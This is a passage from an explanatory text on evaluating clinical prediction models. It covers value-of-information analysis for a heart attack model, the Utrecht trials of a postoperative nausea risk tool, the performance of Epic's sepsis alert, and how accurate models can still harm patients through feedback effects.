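The first term is the net benefit of choosing after learning the truth, and the second is the net benefit of choosing now. An EVPI of 0.0005 is a quarter of the model's lead and is equivalent to half an extra true positive, or 24.5 fewer unnecessary treatments, per 1,000 decisions.

Whether that is a lot depends on the number of decisions. Americans have about 800,000 heart attacks a year, so for a national guideline panel the loss from uncertainty is equivalent to missing 400 true positives a year, or giving 19,600 unnecessary treatments. A true positive here is a patient who would die within 30 days and whom the model flags for more aggressive treatment, which will not always save them. Since validation studies often reuse existing data and cost fairly little, the researchers consider a larger study justified. When they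 used data from all 23,034 American patients, the EVPI at the 2% threshold fell to zero.

### The probability that a model is best

The model had the highest net benefit in 75.9% of the resamples. On a Bayesian reading, this is the probability that using it is the best strategy. A p value can't give this probability, because it is calculated by assuming that there is no difference.

Cruz and Korthauer (2024), in *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis With Bayesdca*, build the whole decision curve in this way. At each threshold, they need the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity. They start with a prior distribution for each, which expresses what they believed before the study, and update it with the counts from the data. They then draw many values from the updated distributions, calculate every strategy's net benefit for each draw, and count how often each strategy has the highest net benefit.

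P(useful) is the chance that a model beats both treating everyone and treating no one, and P(best) is the chance that it also beats every rival model. A hospital that cannot run the best model still needs to know whether the next best one is useful. Analysts can also calculate the chance that one model beats another by some minimum amount, for instance when the first model requires an extra blood test.

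The probability that a model is the best choice does not show how much harm a wrong choice would do. If that probability is 76%, recommending the model without further testing could be safe if a wrong choice would cause a trivial loss, but not if it would cause many deaths. The EVPI accounts for both the probability of a wrong choice and the size of the resulting loss.

The prior can matter a lot in a small study. In the 2025 follow-up, Sadatsafavi and colleagues used a flat prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For sensitivity, this is equivalent to adding one imaginary death that the model catches and one that it misses. The data contain only two real misses, so adding a third makes a large difference. Based on their counts and prior, the model's expected lead falls from 0.0020 to about 0.0002, and they report that the EVPI rises to 0.00125. The annual loss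 from uncertainty rises from 400 true positives to about 1,000.

A flat prior is hard to defend here, because at a threshold of 2% almost any reasonable model will flag most of the patients who die. Cruz and Korthauer suggest priors that expect high sensitivity at low thresholds. But the bootstrap can also be unreliable at low thresholds. In the original GUSTO-I sample, 13% of patients had a predicted risk below 1% and none of them died, so no resample could include a death in that group. At the 1% threshold, the EVPI rose when the sample grew from 250 to 500 patients, although more data should have reduced it.

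### How many more patients to study

No real study provides perfect information, so the follow-up estimates the expected gain from a study of a given size. The computer draws a possible truth from the updated distributions and simulates a new study of, say, 1,000 patients under that truth. It adds the simulated results to the existing data and picks the strategy that now looks best. It records that strategy's net benefit under the same truth, which may be lower than that of a rejected strategy. The expected value of sample information is the average of these net benefits over a million repetitions, minus the net benefit of choosing now.

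The expected gain from studying 1,000 new patients was 0.00101 per decision, equivalent to 806 true positives a year across the United States. This was about four fifths of the gain expected from perfect information, and increasing the study size beyond 4,000 patients added little. At thresholds of 5% and 10%, the expected gain was zero for a study of any size, because data from the first 500 patients had already made the choice clear.

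New data could also help build a better model. *Expected value of sample information calculations for risk prediction model development* (2024) starts from a development sample of 1,000 GUSTO-I patients and uses a threshold of 1%. Another 1,000 patients would be worth 39 true positives a year, and another 16,000 only 82.

### When adoption is hard to reverse

Unlike the bus passenger, who pays nothing to change buses, a hospital that adopts a model has to install software and train staff, and it may struggle to abandon the model later. Sadatsafavi and colleagues therefore say that a decision-maker should choose the option with the highest expected net benefit if implementation costs are comparable. If they are not, the hospital should subtract them from the net benefit. For a hospital that treats 400 heart attacks a year, a lead of 0.0020 in expected net benefit is worth less than one true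 positive a year, so even modest costs could outweigh it.

Cruz and Korthauer add that adopting a model too early can cause losses that can't be recovered. They describe two attitudes to risk without choosing between them. Risk-neutral people adopt the model with the best estimate and treat uncertainty as a reason for research, while risk-averse people wait for more data before changing established practice.

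Waiting can be right even for someone who is neutral about risk. Suppose doctors currently treat everyone, a one-year study would reveal the best strategy, and a health service that adopts the model can never drop it. On the 2022 figures, adopting the model now gains 0.0020 per decision. Waiting gains nothing during the study but 0.0025 per decision afterwards, because the service can reject the model if the study finds a better strategy. The extra 0.0005 per decision makes up for the lost year four years after the study ends, so a service that expects to use the model for longer than that should wait. With the flat prior and a study of 1,000 patients, waiting makes up for the delay about two months after the study ends.

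If the service can easily drop the model later, it should adopt it now and run the study at the same time. It then gets the expected benefit of using the model in the first year as well as the new data. The study may be harder to interpret, though, because doctors who act on the predictions change which patients die.

The calculation uses no p value, so the case against significance tests still holds. But when adoption is permanent, "choose the best estimate" is incomplete advice because it ignores the option of deciding later. A guideline panel can wait, unlike a doctor with a patient in the emergency department, but it should account for any harm to patients from continuing current care in the meantime.

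### One hospital at a time

The annual totals are large because one recommendation would cover every heart attack in the United States. For a hospital that treats 400 heart attacks a year, a study of 1,000 more patients would be worth about 0.4 true positives a year, and collecting their data would take two and a half years. Few hospitals could justify their own validation study on those grounds.

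A stronger reason to validate locally is that a hospital's patients may differ from those in the published study. A model can do harm at one hospital even if it is beneficial on average nationally, just as it can have opposite results for men and women that don't show when both are combined in one curve. The value-of-information figures don't account for such differences, because they assume a homogeneous population and include only sampling error.

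In 2018, Wynants and colleagues proposed a Bayesian method for combining data from several hospitals. It estimates how much prevalence, sensitivity and specificity vary between hospitals, and gives the probability that the model would be the best strategy in a new hospital chosen at random. Vickers and colleagues point out that this probability can be close to 1 at many thresholds even when the intervals around the net benefit curves are wide and overlap. A hospital with fairly typical patients could then reasonably adopt the model without its own study. The probability is much less reassuring for a hospital serving mainly a minority group that the earlier studies barely included, because such a hospital does not resemble a random draw from those in the data.

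## Nausea after surgery, with the risk alone and with advice added

More validation data would show how well a model predicts, but not what doctors do with its predictions. Researchers at the University Medical Center Utrecht in the Netherlands examined this in two studies of nausea after surgery. In the first, anaesthetists saw each patient's predicted risk and decided for themselves how to respond. In the second, the software also showed advice on preventive treatment.

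Nausea fell only in the second study. That seems to favour directive use over assistive use, but the advice was not the only difference between the studies.

### A risk on the screen

The Utrecht model has seven predictors, unlike the four-feature score described earlier. It starts from 0.12 and subtracts 0.017 for each year of age, 0.50 for a smoker and 1.16 for a patient who goes home the same day. It adds 0.36 for a woman, 0.60 for a history of motion sickness or of sickness after surgery, 0.48 for abdominal or middle ear surgery, and 0.35 for anaesthesia with an inhaled gas. The usual logistic formula converts the total to a risk. A 40-year-old woman who does not smoke and has all the other risk factors has a risk of 77% if she stays in hospital. A 60-year-old man who smokes, has minor surgery under intravenous anaesthesia and goes home that day has a risk of 7%.

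Kappen and colleagues had adapted the model to local patients before the first study. The original version had an AUC of only 0.62 in Utrecht, and its high predictions were too high and its low ones too low. The update corrected these predictions and raised the AUC to 0.68, which is still modest. The researchers used the same model in both studies, so a better model does not explain the second result.

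The first study, in 2006 and 2007, was a trial of 79 anaesthetists who treated 12,032 patients. The researchers randomised the doctors rather than the patients, because a doctor who saw the predicted risks for some patients might become better at judging the others. One group saw the predicted risk on screen throughout each operation, and the other worked as usual. Doctors in the first group also attended teaching sessions about the model and the drugs, and after a year they received figures on nausea among their own patients. Nobody told them how much preventive treatment to give at a given level of risk.

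The anaesthetists could choose from four preventive measures, which were the drugs ondansetron, droperidol and dexamethasone, and intravenous anaesthesia in place of gas. The main outcome was any nausea, vomiting or use of a drug to relieve them within 24 hours of surgery. The researchers excluded anaesthetists with fewer than 50 patients, which left 57 anaesthetists and 11,613 patients.

Doctors who saw the risk gave more preventive treatment, with a rate ratio of 2.0 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 2.4), and matched it more closely to the patient's risk. Yet 41% of their patients had nausea, compared with 43% under usual care. The odds ratio was 0.97 (0.87 to 1.10), so the trial did not show that displaying the risk helped patients. It also found no clear evidence of a larger benefit in patients at higher risk.

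### Too little extra prevention

In the raw counts, patients whose doctors saw the risk received about 0.75 preventive measures each, compared with about 0.66 under usual care. The rate ratio of 2.0 makes this change in prescribing look larger than it was. It is not an average increase, because it comes from a regression in which the effect of seeing the risk varies with the risk itself.

That difference could not have prevented much nausea. The Pharmaceutical Journal describes IMPACT, a trial of more than 4,000 high-risk patients in which each of the three drugs reduced nausea by around 26%. If the starting rate is 43%, an extra 0.09 measures per patient would therefore lower it by about one percentage point. The Utrecht researchers had designed their trial to detect a fall of ten points.

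The change in treatment was larger than average among the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risks. Doctors who saw the risk gave these patients about 1.5 measures each, compared with 1.0 under usual care. If the IMPACT figure applied to them, nausea should have fallen from 69% to about 60%, but it was 68%. Chance could account for some of this gap, since fewer than 900 patients in this tenth had complete records. The drugs may also work less well in ordinary practice than in earlier trials, which often recruited high-risk groups such as women having keyhole surgery.

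The anaesthetists in the usual-care group were already giving more preventive treatment to patients at higher risk, about four times as much in the highest tenth as in the lowest. A model with an AUC of 0.68 may not add much to their judgement. Kappen and colleagues (2018) say they could not separate the contributions of the model, the doctors and the drugs because they had tested all three together.

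### What a decision curve would have missed

A decision curve drawn before the trial could have been favourable without predicting this result. When the anaesthetists joined the trial, they stated the risk at which they would give preventive treatment. Kappen, van Loon and colleagues (2015) report in *Barriers and facilitators perceived by physicians when using prediction models in practice* that the median answer was 30% in both groups.

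Among usual-care patients with complete records, nausea affected about 24% of those with a predicted risk below 30% and about 50% of those above it. By Hoessly's condition, a doctor with a threshold of 30% would do better to follow the model than to treat everyone or no one. (Many of these patients had received preventive drugs, which lowers both rates, but allowing for this raises the 24% only to about 27%.)

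Net benefit assumes that doctors follow the threshold exactly. Suppose that they instead treat a share a of the patients above it and a share b of those below, and that within each group their choice is unrelated to who will be sick. Then

net benefit = a × NB model + b × (NB all − NB model),

where NB model is the net benefit of following the model exactly and NB all is that of treating everyone. The expression in brackets is the net benefit of treating only the patients below the threshold, and it is negative whenever the model beats treating everyone.

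The trial's figures give approximate values for a and b, if "treated" means that a patient received at least one preventive measure.

| Policy | Treated above 30% risk | Treated below 30% risk | Net benefit at a 30% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the model exactly | 100% | 0% | 0.208 |
| Treat everyone | 100% | 100% | 0.185 |
| Doctors who saw the risk | 64% | 31% | 0.126 |
| Usual care | 62% | 37% | 0.120 |

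Displaying the risk hardly changed which patients received any prevention. On these figures, it produced a gain of about 0.006 over usual care, out of a possible 0.088. The calculation is rough and leaves out any benefit from the second drug that doctors added for many high-risk patients, which was the main change in their behaviour.

Some departures from the 30% threshold were reasonable. A quarter of the anaesthetists who saw the risk had set their own threshold at 50% or more, and a patient may have a medical reason to avoid a drug. Still, 12% of patients in the highest-risk tenth, whose predicted risks were 59% or more, received no preventive drug even though their doctors could see the risk.

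The table also shows a second gap in the usual decision curve, which compares a model with treating everyone and treating no one. Neither was the practice in Utrecht, and a hospital needs to know whether using a model would lead to better decisions than its doctors already make.

Kappen and colleagues recommend a decision analysis before any expensive trial, to rule out models that are unlikely to help. The analysis can include estimates of how often doctors will act on the prediction and how well the treatment works, and its results depend on how accurate those estimates are. If they could repeat the trial, the researchers would consider observing the anaesthetists beforehand to see how far each one already matched treatment to risk.

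### How the anaesthetists used the number

At the end of the trial, the researchers interviewed eight of the anaesthetists and then sent a survey to all 57, of whom 53 replied. The interviews suggest that many decisions about nausea involved little deliberate calculation. Doctors knew some of the risk factors and formed an impression of the patient, but they could not describe how they weighed one thing against another.

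Doctors who had seen the predicted risks said they used them but could not explain how. One consulted the numbers for a while when deciding whether to give a drug, then gradually stopped without knowing why. Another sometimes remembered only at the end of an operation that the risk had been high. A senior doctor in the usual-care group expected such a number to be "foremost a reminder".

Kappen and colleagues identify several obstacles. Anaesthetists did not regard nausea as a main concern, since it is unpleasant but rarely dangerous, and they had more serious complications to watch for. A percentage also takes effort to use, because during an operation the doctor has to combine it with what they know about the patient, decide whether it is high, and choose how many drugs to give. The researchers think advice would remove much of this work.

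Adding advice would not remove another obstacle, because the model predicts nausea but not the harm of the drugs. Dexamethasone can raise blood sugar, for instance, so a doctor may hesitate to give it to a patient with diabetes. If a tool recommends two drugs for everyone above a certain risk, the doctor still has to check for diabetes. Several doctors also disliked a drug without being able to say why.

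Doctors who had worked with the percentage alone wanted a recommendation as well and expected to follow it usually, while doctors without that experience thought a recommendation would add little. The survey found a similar difference in preference. Perhaps a percentage looks easier to use to doctors who have not tried it. Even the doctors who welcomed advice wanted to be free to reject it.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The doctors were recalling their decisions after the trial, and the researchers had no record of why any patient did or did not receive a drug. In the survey, doctors who had seen the risks had more favourable attitudes towards preventing nausea. But across all the doctors, those with more favourable attitudes did not prescribe more preventive treatment, and their patients did not have less nausea. Persuading anaesthetists that nausea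 matters might therefore not have changed the result.

A displayed risk sometimes has more influence than this. *Surgical decision making in the setting of severe traumatic brain injury* presented neurosurgeons with two written cases. In the first, 30% of those given a risk estimate recommended treatment without surgery, compared with 13% of those not given one. The surgeons given the estimate were also more likely to recommend withdrawing life support. In the second case, the figures were 45% and 37%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The surgeons were answering a questionnaire, not deciding about real patients, but they had time to consider the estimate, and it concerned the main question they faced.

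### Adding advice to the risk

After the trial, the Utrecht researchers kept the predicted risk on the screen and added a recommendation for preventive treatment, based largely on international guidelines. *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* (Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) compared a period of usual care with a later period in which anaesthetists saw both the risk and the recommendation. The study included 1,483 inpatients having planned surgery.

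With the advice, anaesthetists gave patients at greater risk 0.5 more preventive drugs each (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 0.6). The odds ratio for nausea was 0.60 (0.43 to 0.83) overall and 0.45 (0.28 to 0.72) among high-risk patients. If half of patients had nausea under usual care, an odds ratio of 0.60 would mean that about 38% had it with the advice.

Nausea fell more than the extra drugs would lead one to expect. The fall from 50% to 38% is a relative reduction of about a quarter, roughly what IMPACT found for one whole drug per patient. Half a drug per patient would produce an odds ratio of about 0.77, which is inside the confidence interval, so the true effect may be smaller than the estimate. Otherwise, the doctors must have chosen drugs or patients better than before, or something else in the hospital had changed.

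The trial makes the second result harder to interpret. Its highest-risk patients also received, on average, about half a preventive measure more when doctors saw the risk, but their nausea hardly changed. So the two studies differ in how much the extra prevention seemed to help, as well as in how doctors responded to the screen.

### What else differed between the studies

The second study had no group of doctors working without the tool at the same time, so other changes between the two periods, such as new surgical methods, different patients or more attention to nausea, could have contributed to the fall. The trial did have such a group, which makes its result more reliable, although the doctors who saw the risk treated more day-case patients (38% against 27%).

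Of the 42 senior anaesthetists in the second study, 34 had also taken part in the earlier trial and received its results. They knew that displaying the risk had not reduced nausea, and may have concluded that they should prescribe more. If they reached that conclusion before the second study began, it would have affected both periods of the study and should not have biased the comparison between them. But it could still have made them more willing to follow advice than they would have been in 2006.

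Kappen and colleagues acknowledge these problems but think the advice probably caused the improvement. Prescribing rose most for patients at high risk, and nausea fell most in those patients. A general trend towards using more drugs would not obviously produce that pattern. The argument is reasonable, but growing acceptance of guidelines that recommend risk-based prevention could also produce the pattern.

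The cleanest test would randomise anaesthetists to usual care, the risk alone, or the risk with advice, during the same months. The Utrecht studies each compared one format with usual care, so they compare the two formats only indirectly. In 2018, the researchers believed theirs was still the first comparison of the two formats for one model in one setting. Until then, the claim that directive tools have more effect had rested mostly on reviews of many different tools in different hospitals.

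Other work on nausea supports prompting doctors to act but does not isolate the value of advice. Kooij and colleagues reported in 2012 that reminders reduced nausea in general surgical patients. In *Improving peri-operative care using an anaesthesia information management system*, Kooij (2017) studied automatic reminders tailored to the patient and the situation. A study in the ISRCTN register of clinical studies combines advice in the patient record with lessons, posters, reminders and personal feedback, and again compares results before and after they are introduced, so nobody will be able to tell how much of any fall in nausea came from the advice.

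The two Utrecht studies therefore provide good evidence that displaying a risk alone does not improve outcomes, at least for a problem that busy doctors consider minor, and weaker evidence that adding advice does. They do not show that directive tools work better in general, and the researchers say that a probability alone may be enough where doctors are used to reasoning with probabilities.

### When the drugs are cheap

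Nausea is also an unusually easy case for directive use, because the preventive drugs are cheap and fairly safe. If the software recommends an unnecessary dose of ondansetron, the patient loses little. An unnecessary operation would be much worse, so following advice more often is not a benefit in itself. The trial did not actively monitor side effects, so the amount of harm from the extra drugs is unknown. Doctors had cited abnormal heart rhythms and raised blood sugar as reasons for caution.

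Cheap and safe drugs also justify a low threshold. Kappen and colleagues conclude that a hospital that wants to eliminate nausea must accept more liberal use of preventive drugs and set lower thresholds for recommending them. But in the trial's lowest-risk tenth, 18% of usual-care patients had nausea. A doctor with a threshold of 10% should therefore give a drug even to these patients, and cannot use the model to find a sizeable group who should go without.

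Clinical advice has since moved in this direction. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Management of post-operative nausea and vomiting in adults* describes updated guidelines that call for at least two preventive measures in adults at risk. *Postoperative nausea and vomiting* (2022), a review of risk factors and prediction tools, says experts now recommend combined prevention for all patients rather than prevention adapted to each patient's risk. A hospital that follows this advice no longer needs a model to decide whom to treat, though it might still use one to decide who should have an additional drug.

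## Sepsis alerts that fire at a fixed threshold

An unnecessary anti-sickness drug does a patient little harm, but an unnecessary alarm takes a nurse or doctor away from another patient. Sepsis is a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Hospitals accept many unnecessary alarms for it because antibiotics and fluids save more lives the sooner they start. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research that associates each hour of delay with a 4% increase in mortality.

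One of the most widely used alarms relies on the Epic Sepsis Model, which runs inside the electronic record software that Epic Systems sells to many American hospitals. The original version is a logistic regression that calculates a score from 0 to 100 from the patient's record and updates it every 15 to 20 minutes. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre, alerts staff at a score of 6 or more. The hospital's operations committee chose this cut-off from the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggests.

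A sepsis alert that fires at a fixed threshold is a mild form of directive use, because it only prompts staff to look at a patient and doesn't choose a treatment, as drug-dosing software does. But the nurse who responds did not choose the cut-off, and a patient whose score stays at 5, below the cut-off, never triggers an alert, even if that nurse would have wanted to check them.

### Seven thousand alerts at one hospital

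*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or about 7%. The score reached the alert threshold of 6 in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of these involved sepsis. The alert therefore had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%.

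Epic's sepsis prediction model had an AUC of 0.63 among Michigan Medicine patients, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents and other data the company had reported, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. One of the researchers says in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

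By these counts, sepsis occurred in 12.1% of stays with an alert and 5.4% of stays without one. By Hoessly's condition, responding to the alert is better than both checking every patient and checking none only at thresholds between those two rates. This means the most patients a hospital would be willing to check to find one case must be between about 8 and 18.

| Threshold | Respond to alerts | Respond to every patient | Respond to no one |
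|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0135 | 0.0172 | 0 |
| 8% | 0.0081 | −0.0148 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.0042 | −0.0374 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.0179 | −0.1670 | 0 |

Even within that range, the benefit is small. At a threshold of 8%, it is equivalent to finding eight of the about 66 sepsis cases in every 1,000 stays, with no false alarms.

These thresholds are probabilities of sepsis, but the alert's cut-off is a score. Wong and colleagues found that the model was poorly calibrated, so a committee could not assume that a score of 6 meant a 6% risk.

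### A bedside check or a course of antibiotics

If a nurse responds to an alert by examining the patient for a few minutes, a hospital might accept ten checks for each case found, which is a threshold of 10%. At that threshold, the Michigan alert was slightly better than doing nothing.

Giving antibiotics requires a higher threshold than checking on a patient, because antibiotics can cause side effects and unnecessary use encourages resistant bacteria. If doctors had given antibiotics to every patient with an alert, about seven patients without sepsis would have received them for each patient with sepsis.

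The benefit of acting on an alert also depends on how much time it saves, since most patients with sepsis eventually get antibiotics anyway. Suppose that 10% of patients with sepsis die, that each hour of delay raises this risk by a relative 4% (0.4 percentage points), and that the alert brings treatment forward by three hours. Acting on the alert then lowers the risk of death by about 1.2 points. If an unnecessary course of antibiotics is as bad as a 0.1-point increase in the risk of death, treatment is worthwhile when the probability of sepsis is above 0.1/(1.2 + 0.1), or about 8%, and treating every patient with an alert would be worthwhile. If the alert saves only one hour, the threshold rises to 20% and treating all of them would not be worthwhile. The harm figure is invented and the effect of delay may not be causal, but extra antibiotics cannot be justified if the alert saves no time.

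Jercich reports Epic's reply to the Michigan study in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that the low cut-off suited a rapid response team that wanted to assess many patients, and that a higher one would produce fewer false alarms and suit attending physicians and nurses. It said each health system should set a cut-off for each type of user.

This is sound decision theory, but no cut-off works well for a model that ranks patients poorly. EHRIntelligence describes a study that tried cut-offs of 8 to 10. False alarms fell, but between 15% and 22% of patients with confirmed sepsis never reached the cut-off. The model could have identified only 13% to 20% of patients long enough before their clinicians acted to be clinically useful.

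### More patients than staff can check

At thresholds below 5.4%, checking everyone has the highest net benefit on the decision curve. A hospital could reasonably choose a threshold that low, because a check takes few resources and sepsis is often fatal. But at Michigan, checking everyone would have meant covering about 120 stays a day during the study, instead of the 22 that triggered an alert. A single check on arrival would not be enough, because sepsis can start days later.

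If staff cannot check everyone, the alert should be compared with other ways of choosing the same number of patients. Checking a random 18% of patients would have found about 460 cases of sepsis, while the alert found 843. Comparing the alert with nurses' own choices of whom to check would be a harder test.

Staff time then determines the threshold, much as the budget did in Harrell's advertising example. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016) reports the number of false alerts per day at different cut-offs in an emergency department, which helps a hospital plan staff time. Alerting at a predicted risk of 5% identified 76% of cases and typically produced about 10 false alerts a day. Lowering the cut-off to 4% identified 79%, with about 11 false alerts a day. Triage nurses identified 54%, with about six false alerts. A manager may find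 it easier to judge one or two more false alerts a day than to choose between thresholds of 4% and 5%.

The workload also depends on how soon sepsis must follow an alert for the alert to count as correct. At Michigan, staff would have to check about eight patients to find one who developed sepsis at some point in their stay, but 109 to find one who would develop it within the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

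Net benefit gives every false alarm the same weight, however many there are. But staff who receive too many false alarms may start to ignore true ones as well, a problem known as alert fatigue, so later false alarms may do more harm than earlier ones.

### What clinicians had already noticed

In a decision curve, an alert counts as a success if the patient goes on to meet the definition of sepsis, even if a doctor has already ordered antibiotics. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the alert flagged at Michigan, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 alerts. Epic defended the model by citing the same 183 as patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed.

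Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the patients with sepsis whom the alert missed still received timely antibiotics. The combined figures imply that clinicians gave antibiotics late in roughly 870 cases. The alert flagged about 21% of these cases, where staff most needed it, and about 39% of the cases in which treatment was on time.

Kamran and colleagues investigated why, using 77,582 stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020. They looked for orders that suggested a clinician already suspected sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers then measured the model's performance over three periods.

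| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis rate among flagged stays | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout the stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Also before any order that suggested suspicion | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all stays, so an alert provided almost no information before clinicians suspected sepsis. Hardly any threshold would then make the alert better than both default strategies.

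The original model uses antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who suspects sepsis and prescribes them can therefore raise the score, and the software may then alert the same doctor. Researchers call this label leakage because the inputs contain information about the outcome that would not be available when the prediction was needed.

Leakage does not explain the whole decline. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no data on clinicians' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Less information is available early in a stay, and the evaluation method may also have contributed. It uses each patient's highest score, and patients without sepsis may have had more time to reach a high one before their observation period ended.

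Another problem is how researchers define the start of sepsis. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* presented 153 clinicians with descriptions of eight real cases. The clinicians recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7 hours before the onset time under Sepsis-3, a widely used definition. An alert that fires 5 hours before that onset may count as early in a study but come too late to change what a doctor does.

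### Pneumonia and asthma

Treatment can also make a dangerous condition look harmless. In the 1990s, researchers trained models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat others at home. One model learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and had often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowered their death rate.

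Rich Caruana and colleagues described the case in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), which *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) cites when discussing prediction models and treatment decisions. The model correctly predicted that patients with asthma would rarely die under the care they had been receiving. But a hospital that sent them home because of this prediction would have removed the care that kept their death rate low.

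Caruana and colleagues argued for models that doctors can read and correct. This helps when the mistake is as obvious as the one about asthma. But deleting asthma from the model would not reveal how many patients with asthma would die if treated at home, because the records include few who were. Similar mistakes may involve features that no doctor would think to question.

Sepsis records have the same problem. If early antibiotics stop an infection, the patient may never meet the criteria for sepsis, and an alert for that patient counts as a false alarm. A model trained on many such patients could underestimate how dangerous their symptoms are. Counting these alerts as false alarms makes an alert look less accurate than it is, whereas leakage makes it look more accurate, and the records alone are not enough to determine which effect is larger.

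### Accurate predictions that harm patients

The asthma model would probably have become less accurate once hospitals acted on it, as patients it classified as low-risk began to die. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a worse possibility, in which a model harms patients while its accuracy stays the same or improves.

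In one example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer but wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with slow-growing tumours live longer, so the hospital decides to treat only them, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

In an invented example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. If everyone has radiotherapy, 70 patients with slow-growing tumours and 50 with fast-growing tumours survive for six months. If a new policy withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, only 30 of them survive that long. The policy causes 20 more deaths within six months, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70.

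The model learned how long patients survived under the old policy. The new policy reduces radiotherapy only for patients with fast-growing tumours, so its effect depends on how much radiotherapy helps them, which the model does not estimate. Radiotherapy does help them, so their survival falls. They already had the worse outlook, so the gap between the groups widens, survival becomes easier to predict, and the AUC rises. Someone who monitored only the AUC would conclude that the policy was a success.

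With a sepsis alert, the danger is the opposite. A hospital could switch off an alert that is saving lives because its AUC has fallen. Staff give more care to patients with high scores, and if that care works, fewer of these patients deteriorate. Their rate of deterioration moves closer to that of patients with low scores, which lowers the AUC.

Checking calibration does not solve the problem. If patients with a predicted risk of 30% had a 30% event rate both before and after the hospital started using the model, their outcomes have not changed. Either their treatment stayed the same, or changing it made no difference. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for treatment decisions.

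They suggest that a beneficial alert could produce disappointing results like those at Michigan. But Kamran and colleagues say the 2021 study had removed stays in which an alert could have fired, so clinicians' responses to alerts can hardly explain the AUC of 0.63 in the remaining stays.

The proof covers only a single feature with two possible values, such as fast or slow growth, and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. But doctors already choose which patients to treat for sepsis. Simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues show that the harmful pattern can occur without extreme treatment effects, but not how often it occurs in real hospitals.

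A rule that withholds treatment can also prevent anyone from discovering that it is wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives the example of ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital does not offer ECMO to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%, and the model puts stem-cell transplant recipients in that group. More of them may then die, as the model predicted. If the machines improve, the hospital will have no new records of transplant recipients who survived on them. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* treats this loss of learning as a problem even where the prediction does not change the outcome.

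### Trials and the revised Epic model

The trial evidence on sepsis alerts is mixed. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 randomised trial by Tarabichi and colleagues in an emergency department. The warning went to pharmacists as well as the treating clinicians, and patients received antibiotics sooner. By contrast, Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which the Epic model did not improve the time to antibiotics. Involving a pharmacist may matter as much as the prediction, just as advice may have mattered in Utrecht.

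An alert can also change care without clearly saving lives. Giannini (2019) evaluated a different machine-learning alert, which was correct 29% of the times it fired, more than twice the rate of Epic's at Michigan. Staff ordered slightly more lactate tests and fluids, and patients reached intensive care sooner. Mortality did not differ significantly, although the study could have missed a small benefit.

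Epic released a revised model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the revised model in 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and was higher than the original model's at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers set the cut-off at each one to identify 60% of sepsis cases.

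| Health system | Cut-off score | Sepsis rate with an alert | Sepsis rate without an alert | Median lead over clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 2% | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 3% | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 1% | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 1% | 3.2 hours |

In Oregon, for example, the revised alert beats both defaults at thresholds from 3% to 26%, a much wider range than for the original model at Michigan. It could therefore suit more kinds of response, though still not one that is justified only when sepsis is more likely than not.

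A single national cut-off would be a mistake, because Emory needed a score of 37 to identify the same share of cases that Michigan identified with 14. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* also reports that the original model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

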